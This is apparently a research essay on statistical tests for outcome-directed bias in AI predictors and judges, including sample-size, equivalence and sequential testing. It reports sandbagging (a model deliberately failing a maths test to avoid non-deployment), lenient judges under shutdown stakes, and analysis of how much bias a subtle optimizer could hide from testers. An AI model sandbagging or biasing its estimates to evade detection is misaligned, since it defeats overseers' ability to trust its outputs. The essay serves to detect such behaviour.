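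Agreement among the paraphrases shows only that the predictor is robust to wording, since s is the same in all of them. If the swap produces no difference beyond the wording effect, that is evidence against a bias that responds to stated consequences and is large enough for the test to detect. The test would miss the fixed habit from the previous section, which lowers both answers equally and so cancels out of the difference. The earlier regression can detect such a habit but may not identify its cause, so both tests are needed.

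A null result is also uninformative if the predictor didn't understand the consequences of its answer. The tester can check this by asking it separately how likely account K is to stay open after an answer of 4%, and how likely the plan is to succeed if the account stays open. A better check is to fine-tune a copy of the predictor to have a known bias toward the plan and see whether the test detects it. The predictor may also recognise the question as a test and answer without its usual bias.

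### When the consequences are evidence

A changed estimate is a sign of bias only if the correct estimate has stayed the same, and describing the consequences can change the correct estimate. If the context says that a high estimate will make the hospital call in extra staff, an unbiased predictor may reasonably raise its estimate, because hospitals prepare for procedures that somebody already thinks are dangerous.

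Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. Suppose operators write the first of two arrangements twice as often for harmful procedures as for harmless ones, and the second equally often for both. An exact posterior of 8% under the second arrangement becomes 14.8% under the first, a difference of log 2, or 0.69, in log-odds. A tester would wrongly report half of that, 0.35, as directed bias. The canteen control removes the error only if the choice of arrangement is equally informative for both accounts. Choosing the arrangement by coin toss is safer because the choice is then uninformative for either account, as long as the context mentions the toss and the predictor treats that statement as true.

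The other danger is that acting on the answer changes the event. If a high estimate stops tomorrow's procedure, the procedure injures nobody, so an honest answer depends on how people will respond to it. The example avoids this by asking about last March. Arithmetic problems and artificial worlds with stated rules are also safe, because acting on an answer can't change which answer is correct. Questions of the form "If they carried this out, would it injure anyone?" are less safe, because closing an account might change how people carried it out.

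The safest test questions, like exactly solvable problems, differ from those a guardrail handles in use, so the tester has to assume that the bias would be similar for tomorrow's procedure.

### Opinions as evidence, and opinions to please

Tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, face the same problem. If a model raises its estimate after a user says that a negotiation will end in a deal, it may be sycophantic or it may be using the opinion as evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking for each probability in three ways: with no opinion, with an opinion attributed to a named third person, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The third person's opinion supplies roughly the same information, so the paper counts any shift beyond the one it produces, toward the user's opinion, as sycophancy.

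The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether people in a given country would find them acceptable. The table gives the average shifts in log-odds when Atwell and colleagues asked for a probability once.

| Model | No opinion to third person | Third person to user | No opinion to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
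| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

A shift of 1.16 moves an answer from 50% to 76%, and a shift of 0.07 moves it from 50% to 52%. The third-person condition made the most difference for GPT-4o-mini. Without it, the model would have seemed about five times as sycophantic, because most of its shift occurred regardless of who held the opinion.

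The measured shift toward the user depends on the procedure. When Atwell and colleagues took five random samples per question instead of a single answer, the shift fell to 0.35 for the smallest model and rose to 0.12 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a small check on Llama 3.2 3B, replacing "believes" with "is pretty sure" raised the shift from 0.62 to 0.86. Some of that increase may be reasonable, since a confident opinion can be better evidence than a tentative one. It might also be reasonable to trust a user more than a stranger, so even the third-person control does not fully separate flattery from the use of information.

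Atwell and colleagues also measured whether sycophancy made the answers less consistent with Bayes' rule. They asked each model for the probability of an outcome X before some evidence E, and for the probability of E with and without X, and calculated the answer that these numbers imply:

P(X|E) = P(E|X)·P(X) / [P(E|X)·P(X) + P(E|not X)·P(not X)]

Suppose a model gives X a prior of 50% and says that E has a probability of 60% if X happens and 20% if it doesn't. After learning E, it should give X a probability of 75%. Suppose it answers 65% instead, then changes its answer to 75% when the user says that X will happen. The second answer is correct, but the model changed it because of the user's statement, not the evidence.

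In the experiments, sycophancy increased the error where a model had moved too far toward the outcome, and usually reduced it where the model had moved too little. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.03 in the first group and fell by 0.09 in the second, but barely changed over all the questions.

These results don't give a value for β, because an opinion is not a consequence. They do suggest another control for the stakes test. The tester can keep the description of the two accounts the same but say that a different forecaster's answer will decide what happens to them. Both versions reveal the same information about the procedure, but s is 0 in the new one because the predictor's own answer has no effect. A shift that appears only when the predictor's own answer decides what happens to the accounts is much harder to explain as honest updating.

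### Judges who know what their verdicts will cause

The published experiment closest to a stakes test uses language models to judge other models' replies. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 replies and asked three judges to label each one "safe" or "unsafe". The replies ranged from safe advice and polite refusals to openly harmful instructions. The researchers kept the replies fixed and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the question. One version included no consequences. In the other three, they told the judges that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. The three judges and four prompts produced 18,240 verdicts.

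The judges were generally more lenient when the prompt mentioned consequences. The largest shift across the two safety benchmarks was for DeepSeek-R1-32B on borderline harmful replies in HarmBench, where the deployment prompt cut the share of "unsafe" verdicts from 33.1% to 23.3%. On the other benchmark, WildGuard, the same prompt raised that judge's share for borderline replies by 2.4 points.

Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 percentage points for the nine combinations of judge and consequence. Averaging their detailed results for the two safety benchmarks gives smaller shifts, from −0.3 to −2.6 points, though all nine are still negative. But the three consequence prompts share one baseline, so if that baseline was slightly strict by chance, all three would look lenient.

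They expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter, since approving a harmful model would then hurt many people, and they call the leniency a paradox. The leniency would be less surprising if the judge favoured the model it was judging. Depending on the prompt, a lenient verdict spares that model from retraining or shutdown, or gets it deployed, so the direction variable for the outcome "this model stays in use" has the same sign in all three prompts. None of the prompts reverses the consequences, for example by telling the judge that models with *high* scores will be shut down. Under that prompt, a judge protecting the model would have to become stricter.

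The experiment doesn't distinguish a judge of that kind from one that becomes lenient after reading any serious announcement. The baseline prompt was a single neutral sentence, while the others added a passage headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" about safety monitoring, an audit or a decision on deployment. A control passage of the same length and tone that mentioned no consequences would have shown how much of the shift came from the wording.

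Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words about retraining, shutdown, deployment or stakes, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that monitoring the reasoning would not reveal the bias. The result is at least a good reason to compare answers rather than rely on explanations. But it doesn't show that the consequences caused the shift, since a model reacting to an irrelevant phrase probably wouldn't mention the phrase either.

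Changes that should have no effect on a verdict often do affect it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that reversing the order of two answers changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in the comparison. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) accounts for how often a judge's verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated. Beyond that rate, the median language-model judge of 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, averaged over twelve tests for bias. These figures count changes in both directions, so they are not directly comparable with the net shift that Gupta and colleagues report, but they are a strong reason to include a wording control.

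An irrelevant influence can also push in only one direction. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), judges saw a few worked examples before deciding whether to accept answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples ended in acceptance, the judges accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than human raters did, but they stayed close to the human rate when the same proportion ended in rejection. A tester who added a sentence about consequences and saw the judge become more lenient could easily mistake such a one-sided reaction for a preference about the outcome. Swapping the consequences guards against this, because a judge that becomes lenient whenever consequences are mentioned will do so in both versions.

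*The Silent Judge* (2025) kept two responses the same and swapped their labels, "new" (2025) and "old" (1950). On one set of creative writing, the swap moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% in favour of whichever response had the newer label, and Gemini's by 4%. Replacing the labels with consequences, "the operators will close account K" and "the operators will leave account K open", would make this a test for β, with account M as the control.

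### Adding noise to the weights

The tester can also change the network's weights instead of the prompt. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to the weights of models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. A sandbagging model has to work out the right answer, or at least recognise it, and then take an extra step to avoid giving it. Noise may disrupt that step before it damages the model's knowledge, in which case the score rises. A model that isn't sandbagging has no such step, so noise should mostly lower its score.

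Tice and colleagues tried a hundred strengths of noise with five random draws, and divided the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. This *improvement ratio* is slightly above 1 even for most honest models, because the best of many attempts benefits from luck. When models were instructed to do their best, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14. When the same models were instructed to answer wrongly, it was higher for every pairing of model and benchmark, ranging from 1.18 to 10.3.

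They also tested Mistral Large without instructing it to fail. They told it to do as well as possible on school mathematics problems, but before reaching the problems it read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It answered 66.6% of 30 problems correctly and wrote in its reasoning that it was getting some wrong on purpose. Two versions of the model with noise added to their weights answered all 30 correctly and did not mention the note.

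In the control for this case, which was also a stakes test, Tice and colleagues changed the note to say that the model would not be deployed if it did *poorly*, and the improvement ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.08. The answer to a mathematics problem is the same whatever the note says, so the note can't be evidence about it. Comparing the two notes is therefore a cleaner test of stated consequences than the experiment with judges, although it involves one model and 30 problems.

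Like a sandbagging model, a directed predictor has to do extra work that noise may disrupt. To favour the plan, it has to work out for each question whether a high answer helps or hurts. If noise makes it get the direction wrong a quarter of the time, its bias falls by half. The bias might then shrink while the estimates remain fairly accurate.

Accuracy is a poor way to detect that noise has removed a small bias. Suppose β is 0.30 and the undirected errors have a standard deviation of 0.50 (invented numbers). The typical error is √(0.30² + 0.50²) = 0.58. If noise removes the bias completely but adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.30, the typical error is still 0.58. A tester should therefore re-estimate β at each noise level and check whether it shrinks toward zero. For a predictor without outcome-directed bias, β should stay near zero throughout, even as a and b change.

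### A harder test of the noise method

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners later tried the method on models built to resist detection. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify which were sandbagging. It classified one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when it trained them.

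The second team did not try noise during the game, but Taylor and colleagues tested it afterwards, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but smaller than the variation within either group. The ratio often rose even when the password had switched the sandbagging off. For models that were only prompted to sandbag, it was about 2, much as Tice and colleagues had found.

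Taylor and colleagues judged the method unreliable and unable to distinguish sandbagging from a model's ordinary failure to show what it can do. They had trained their models directly, in one case to imitate a weaker model's outputs. A habit learned this way may be spread through the same weights the model uses for useful work, leaving no separate step for noise to disrupt. But Tice and colleagues found high ratios, 3.1 and 5.0, in two password-locked models of their own, so training a behaviour into a model doesn't always protect that behaviour from noise.

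When noise leaves β unchanged, the predictor may have a bias that withstands it as well as its knowledge does. If β was near zero and stays there, the test adds no information to the original measurement. A fall in β shows that the bias is more fragile than the network's abilities, but it doesn't establish that the network has a goal, because the noise might have disrupted an association between words that happened to correlate with s.

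Fine-tuning, another way to change the weights, worked better for the audit. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the honest models, so it was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. One model that underperformed only on a cybersecurity benchmark didn't improve on that benchmark after training on other tasks. By analogy, training a predictor on exactly solvable problems might correct its estimates on those problems but leave a bias about passwords and servers in place.

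### Models that notice the noise

Noise tests would be harder to interpret if the network could detect the noise. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested this on eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026). They gave a model two sentences and disturbed its *activations*, the numbers passing between its layers, while it processed one of them. They either added random numbers to the activations or set some of them to zero (*dropout*). They then asked the model which sentence it had been processing during the disturbance. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right.

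Fornasiere and colleagues also asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals, to check whether the disturbance made the models more likely to choose one sentence whatever the question was. Each model had a range of strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly.

When asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, the models wrongly answered yes at most 12.6% of the time. When the disturbance was strongest, most models answered yes for at least 66% of the sentences with dropout and 95.9% of those with added noise. Telling dropout from noise was much harder. Without examples to learn from, only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate at this as both types of disturbance grew stronger.

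These experiments disturbed activations, often in one sentence while leaving the sentence beside it undisturbed. Tice and colleagues disturbed weights, which affects how the model processes all its input, and nobody has shown that models detect weight disturbances as well as activation disturbances. Fornasiere and colleagues also did not test whether models change their behaviour after detecting a disturbance.

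The test can still work if the predictor recognizes the noise. If the predictor dropped its bias whenever it detected noise, β would be smaller with noise than without it, which would reveal the bias. To pass, it would have to keep its bias despite the damage. Hiding the bias would be easier if the developers used dropout in training and switched it off afterwards, as many have done. The predictor could then be accurate whenever it detected dropout and biased otherwise, without any clue in the prompt. Fornasiere and colleagues raise this possibility, though according to the developers' documentation, none of their eight models was exposed to noise or dropout in training. A tester can partly guard against such hidden bias by measuring β under the exact conditions of deployment, with no noise or dropout unless deployment includes them.

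Asking the predictor whether it detects a disturbance is not a good safeguard. More than 95% of the time, Olmo3.1-32B correctly identified which of two sentences had been disturbed, but it rarely answered "yes" when shown a single disturbed sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues compared its training stages and found that later training had made it more likely to answer "no" to any question without a clear answer, but no less sensitive to the disturbance.

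## How many test queries are needed

Any of these tests can miss a real bias if the tester asks too few questions. The number needed depends on the size of the bias, the noise in each measured deviation, and the risk of error the tester will accept. The numbers below are invented unless a source is named, and the calculations assume that the predictor answers test questions the same way it answers real ones.

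### The basic formula

Suppose half of n independent questions have s = +1, half have s = −1, and the two halves have the same references. As before, half the difference between the two groups' average deviations estimates β. The standard error of this estimate is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

A one-sided test at the 5% level reports a bias when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For the estimate to pass that line 80% of the time, the true β has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond it. So β must be 2.487 standard errors, which gives

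n = (z_α + z_power)²·σ²/β² = 6.18·σ²/β²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a two-sided version for comparing language models. If the references are exact, σ = 0.5 and β = 0.05, then n is 6.18 × 0.25/0.0025, or about 620. A bias of 0.05 lowers an estimate of 8% to 7.6%. Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many questions.

The tester has to estimate σ from a pilot, and if σ is really 0.7, n doubles. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, tried planning from pilots on a public collection of trained networks. When they used the pilot's variance unadjusted, experiments designed for 80% power had only 60% to 66%. Using an upper confidence bound on the variance raised power to between 78% and 80% but required about 50% more training runs.

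Averaging several answers to each question also reduces σ if the predictor's answers vary between runs. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

### Why rare harms are the hardest case

A resolved event serves as a reference with a standard deviation of about 1/√(p(1−p)), so we replace σ² with 1/(p(1−p)) and n becomes 6.18/(p(1−p)β²). *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) gives the corresponding variance for a constant shift in the log-odds of medical risk estimates.

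| Bias β | Exact references, σ = 0.5 | References with noise of 1 | Outcomes, harm in 10% of cases | Outcomes, harm in 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 125 | 1,100 | 99,000 |
| 0.10 | 155 | 775 | 6,900 | 620,000 |
| 0.05 | 620 | 3,100 | 27,500 | 2.5 million |

The last two columns leave out the predictor's own noise, which adds about 2% at most.

For a bias of 0.05, both columns imply roughly the same number of harmful events, 2,750 in the first and 2,500 in the second. The harmless cases contribute little evidence, because biased and unbiased predictors predict almost the same number of them. At a true rate of 0.1%, the biased predictor gives 0.095%, a difference of five harms in 100,000 cases.

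For this reason, medical statisticians often treat the number of events as the effective sample size, as Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) explain in *External validation of clinical prediction models*. A common rule is to use at least 100 events and 100 non-events. When harms are rare, 100 events are enough to detect a β of about 0.25, five times the bias in the bottom row. In simulations by Snell and colleagues, even 200 of each often gave imprecise estimates of calibration.

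Seeing no harmful outputs is also weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful output in 520 independent trials. It takes 9,204 trials without harm to shift the odds between a rate of 0.1% and half that rate by a factor of 100. But a model with the lower rate would produce no harmful output in that many trials only about 1% of the time, so a practical test must allow for some harmful outputs and be larger still. Halving the rate also changes its log-odds by 0.69, about fourteen times the β of 0.05.

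When the reference probabilities are exact, an event's rarity doesn't affect n as long as σ stays the same. For harms with a probability of 0.1%, one exactly solvable question is as informative as about 4,000 resolved events. This is a strong reason to use exactly solvable questions, even though they may not resemble real ones closely.

### Related questions

Testers usually produce large question sets by filling in templates, which cause the same problem as shared scenarios. If each template gives m questions whose errors have correlation ρ, the required n grows by the factor

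1 + (m − 1)·ρ

With 20 questions per template and a within-template correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. This raises the number of questions needed from 620 to about 2,970, drawn from roughly 150 templates.

Miller measured the effect for Anthropic models on benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so a given precision would take about nine times as many questions as the naive one implies. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

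The factor of 4.8 assumes that all the questions from a template have the same s. If the tester balances s within each template, as with scenarios, the factor falls to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and about 500 questions from 25 templates are enough. This factor comes from applying Miller's formula for clustered errors to each deviation multiplied by its s. The 25 templates are enough only if the bias is about equally strong in all of them. If β varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1, the tester needs 50 templates.

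Twenty-five templates are also too few for reliable clustered standard errors. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. It puts the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are only 11 to 20 clusters. More templates with fewer questions from each would therefore be better.

### Searching many outcomes

If the tester has no particular outcome in mind and tests 10,000 candidates at the 5% level, an unbiased predictor will produce about 500 false alarms. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005 per test. This raises z_α from 1.645 to 4.417 and (z_α + 0.842)² from 6.18 to 27.7, so n grows about 4.5 times, to 2,770. Testing a million candidates would require only about 6 times the original n.

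However, n includes only questions whose answers affect the outcome being tested. If a typical question affects one candidate in a hundred, the tester needs a pool of about 277,000 questions to have 2,770 for each candidate. The corrections also multiply, so with the less favourable templates, where s never varies, the 2,770 become about 13,300.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a search of this sort for biases that do not appear in language models' stated reasoning. The search used a Bonferroni correction and between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs for each suspected bias. At typical sample sizes, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 to 5 percentage points in the models' decisions. The 52 biases it found were smaller than that, averaging 3.4 points, so it probably missed others of similar size.

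### Bias in one query out of a hundred

The formula also assumes that the bias is present on every relevant question. Suppose instead that it affects 1% of queries and shifts their log-odds by 1. A random sample of 300 queries has a 95% chance of including at least one affected query, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But an affected query would be hard to recognise, because a shift of 1 is two standard deviations of the noise, and about seven of the 300 would look that extreme by chance.

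Averaged over all queries, the shift is 0.01. The variance is about 0.26, slightly above 0.25 because some queries are shifted and others are not. A test of the mean therefore needs about 16,000 queries (6.18 × 0.26/0.01²), of which only about 160 are shifted.

Counting extreme deviations is more efficient. With about 5,000 queries, normally distributed noise would push about 7 estimates more than 1.5 log-odds units toward the target outcome. The biased predictor would produce about 15 such deviations, enough to give the test roughly 80% power. This calculation depends on the noise being normal, but real networks may make large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. A tester can check this by counting equally large deviations away from the target outcome, though this comparison needs more data.

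Statisticians call this problem the detection of a *sparse mixture*. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes it as deciding whether all observations come from one distribution or a small fraction come from another. The *higher criticism* test counts extreme results at many cut-offs and uses the cut-off with the largest excess over chance. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* finds it consistently better than Bonferroni for such problems. Cai and Wu (2012) prove in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that, under mild conditions and in large samples, it can detect any sparse mixture that another test could. It does not require knowing how many observations are shifted or by how much.

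Knowing which situation to test helps far more. If the tester already suspects the right one, such as the absence of the security staff, a handful of queries about it will reveal a shift of 1.

### Why a negative result is not a clean bill of health

Suppose a predictor has a β of 0.05 and the tester asks 25 questions. The standard error is 0.1, and the test misses the bias 87% of the time. If failing to find a bias counted as passing, developers could pass by asking fewer questions. *Replication of null results* points out that even a study with 80% power misses a real effect of the planned size one time in five.

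Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a nonsignificant result. Spiro used 179 forecasting questions to test whether human forecasters had picked up the biases of language models. The estimated effect was 0.023 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.073). The test had only 23% power to detect an effect of that size, so the nonsignificant result is weak evidence that there was no effect. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give 80% power. But if the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 500 questions would give about 46%, and 80% would take about 1,300.

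In *equivalence testing*, the tester first chooses the largest tolerable bias, β_max, and starts from the hypothesis that the true bias is at least that large, rather than zero. The predictor passes only if the data reject this hypothesis. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses the same rule to audit insurance-style price disparities.

The tester calculates an upper confidence bound, the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, and checks whether it is below β_max. With 620 exact references, the standard error is 0.02. An estimate of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.043, which supports the claim that β is below 0.05. An estimate of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.053, which is inconclusive because the test shows neither that there is a bias nor that any bias is tolerable. With 10,000 questions, the same estimate of 0.02 would show that the bias is real but tolerable.

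If the true β is zero, a one-sided test with the same 620 questions as before has an 80% chance of ruling out a bias of β_max = 0.05 or more. Ruling out a bias of 0.05 in either direction takes about 857 questions by Lakens's formula. The number needed grows quickly as the true bias approaches the limit. If β is 0.025, the one-sided test needs about 2,500 questions because the difference to detect is half as large.

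### Choosing the largest tolerable bias

Lakens allows researchers who have no practical basis for a limit to use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is a bad rule for a safety test, because those who spend the least on the test get the loosest standard. Knopov and Shvai set the limit at the smallest difference that would change the decision, and fix it before the experiment.

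For a guardrail, the tester can calculate the number of queries from the harm it must prevent. Suppose a plan has three steps with a reference probability of 8% each, the threshold is 5%, and errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without bias, each step has a 16% chance of passing and the whole plan has a 0.4% chance. If the developers can accept a 1% chance for the whole plan, the pass rate for each step can rise to 21.5%, which corresponds to a β of 0.11. Showing that β is below 0.11 takes about 130 queries with exact references.

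The tolerable β depends heavily on the plan. Under the same assumptions, the twenty-step plan has a 1% chance of passing only when β reaches 0.91. A one-step plan passes 16% of the time even without bias, so the developers would have to reduce the ordinary errors or lower the threshold. Shared errors also reduce the tolerable β. If the same error applied to every step of the three-step plan, that plan would also pass 16% of the time without bias. The limit on β should therefore be based on the shortest dangerous plan and a realistic estimate of how far errors are shared.

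The error rates are also a choice. In an equivalence test, the 5% level is the risk of clearing a predictor whose bias is exactly at the limit, and the 80% power is the chance of clearing an unbiased one. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the evidence has to favour safety by 100 to 1. For a test of β, moving to a 1% level and 90% power roughly doubles n, from 620 to about 1,300.

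### Stopping early

A tester who checks results as they arrive can use two of the gamblers described earlier, one betting that β is 0.05 and the other that it is zero. The test ends when either has multiplied her money by 20. If σ is known to be 0.5 and the noise is normal, this takes about 540 questions on average when β is exactly zero or 0.05, compared with about 1,080 for a test of fixed size with a 5% risk of each error. The average is highest, at about 900, when β is halfway between those values, though a single test can run much longer. Questions from one template have to count as a single bet.

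The tester can also report a *confidence sequence*, a range for β that remains valid however often anyone checks it. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) constructs one for audits of data labels. For each possible value, one imaginary gambler bets that the true value is higher and another bets that it is lower. The 95% confidence range contains every value for which neither gambler has ever reached 40 times their starting money.

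Results from independent audits can be combined by multiplying the gambler's final wealth in each. This wealth is an *e-value*, which *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines as a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The product of independent e-values is also an e-value. If two independent audits end at 5 and 4, their product is 20, which is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

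A bound on β applies only to the network the tester examined, so the tester needs to check again after each update. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of betting to look for changes in a model's behaviour.

### Retraining with several seeds

A claim about the training procedure, rather than one network, requires a sample of retrained networks as well as a sample of questions. If β has a standard deviation of σ_seed between runs, and the tester asks each of R networks n fresh questions, the variance of the average estimate is

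σ_seed²/R + σ²/(R·n)

Only retraining reduces the first term. With a σ_seed of 0.05 and 620 questions per network, showing that the procedure's average β is below 0.05 takes nine training runs if the true average is zero. It would take eight even with unlimited questions. Both figures allow for estimating the variance from so few runs. Using the same questions for every network requires fewer questions in total, but any effect those questions have on all the networks alike will not average out.

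Knopov and Shvai began with an experiment that had too few runs. It compared two methods of training an image model, using two runs per method and a score from 0 to 1 for recognising unfamiliar images. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, but the experiment failed to show that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01. They calculate that it had only about a 3% chance of showing this, and that raising the chance to 80% would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

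An average over seeds can also hide an occasional bad run. Knopov and Shvai warn that when a small fraction of runs fail outright, five runs will often include no failure. If one run in ten produced a strongly biased predictor, five runs would miss it 59% of the time. Even if all five networks are unbiased, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45%, and lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. Few developers could afford to train a large predictor 59 times. They can train small versions that many times instead, if they assume that the failure rate is similar at full size. They can also test the one network they intend to deploy with as many questions as its β_max requires.

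## How much bias a subtle optimizer could hide

The sample sizes in the previous section apply to particular tests, and a better statistic might detect smaller biases. But no statistic can beat the limit calculated here, which shows how far a *subtle optimizer*, a predictor that favours an outcome while passing its tests, could push events. The calculation starts by assuming that the predictor can't tell test questions from real ones. Numbers without a named source are invented.

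### A limit on every possible test

Suppose a tester has n questions with exact references, knows s for each, and has already corrected for the ordinary patterns a and b. The tester multiplies each deviation by its s. For an unbiased predictor, the results scatter around zero with standard deviation σ, and for a biased one they scatter around β. Any test, however complicated, is a rule that reports bias for some sets of n results and not for others.

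The *total variation distance* V between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Raising the alarm is an event, so the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate by more than V. This distance is awkward to calculate for many questions at once. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, therefore use an upper limit on it, Pinsker's inequality:

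V ≤ √(D/2)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the advantage of adding up over independent questions. For each possible result e, take the logarithm of how much more probable e is with the bias than without it. With normal noise, this logarithm is (2βe − β²)/(2σ²). D is its average when the bias is present. Since e then averages β, each question contributes β²/(2σ²), and n questions contribute n times as much. Pinsker's inequality then gives

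detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √n·β/(2σ)

When the bias β equals σ/√n, the right-hand side is 1/2 for any number of questions. The exact limit for normal noise is 0.38, and a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a bias of this size only 26% of the time. If the bias is a tenth as large, no test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than five percentage points.

With 10,000 questions and a σ of 0.5, σ/√n is 0.005. A shift of that size raises an estimate from 5% to 5.02%, and an ordinary test would need about 62,000 questions to detect it with 80% power.

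The dependence on √n extends beyond normal noise. Bash and colleagues note that the divergence is generally proportional to the square of a small change, and the same reasoning then applies. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) extends the corresponding law for hidden messages to other kinds of additive noise.

### The square-root law for hidden messages

Bash and colleagues studied a problem in which Alice sends Bob a radio signal while a warden, Willie, tries to work out whether she is transmitting or the channel carries only noise. Alice can avoid detection by transmitting weakly, but a weak signal carries less information. Bash and colleagues prove that she can safely send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel, so using it 100 times as much lets her hide only ten times as many bits. If she tries to send more than that, then as n grows, either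 Willie almost certainly detects her or Bob can't reliably decode the message.

The same law holds in *steganography*, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files such as images. Ker found in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* that the amount someone can safely hide in a collection of files grows only as the square root of the number of files. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* adapts the result to a single file and reports experiments with three real hiding methods.

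For a predictor, the corresponding quantity is its total shift, n·β. A bias of σ/√n per question adds up to σ√n, which is 50 units of log-odds over 10,000 questions and 500 over a million. As the number of questions grows, a larger total can stay hidden even though the shift per question shrinks toward zero.

The comparison isn't exact, because Willie knows less than the tester does. Alice and Bob share a secret codebook, so Willie doesn't know which way each part of the signal should go. He can look only for a slight increase in the overall power. The tester is in the same position if nobody has coded s and each question's sign might as well be a coin toss. The bias then no longer moves the average, and only raises the variance of the deviations from σ² to σ² + β². The divergence per question falls to about β⁴/(4σ⁴), and Pinsker's inequality gives

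detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ (β²/(2σ²))·√(n/2)

With 10,000 questions and a σ of 0.5, this reaches 1/2 at a β of about 0.06, twelve times the earlier figure. Halving the bias that can stay hidden now takes 16 times as many questions, instead of four times as many. Even this assumes that the tester knows the ordinary noise well enough to notice a rise in variance from 0.2500 to 0.2535. Nobody is likely to know the noise in a real network that precisely.

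Most testers will fall between the two cases. With a list of 10,000 candidate outcomes that includes the right one, correcting for multiple tests means that detecting the same bias takes about 4.5 times as many questions. If the number of questions is fixed, the amount of bias that can go undetected roughly doubles. This is a strong reason to draw up such a list, even if most of it is guesswork.

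### Counting flipped decisions

A shift of 0.005 in log-odds matters only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a guardrail makes 100 million decisions, and the estimates near its threshold have a density of 20% per unit of log-odds. Shifting every estimate by 0.005 toward the target outcome moves 0.20 × 0.005 = 0.1% of them across the threshold, which changes 100,000 decisions.

Each of these decisions was a close call. If the threshold is 5%, the guardrail permits some actions whose estimates should have been just above 5% and blocks others whose estimates should have been just below it. Nobody reviewing one of these decisions would see anything wrong. Ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 also puts about 8% of the decisions, or 8 million, on the wrong side of the threshold, so the biased decisions are a small minority even of the mistakes.

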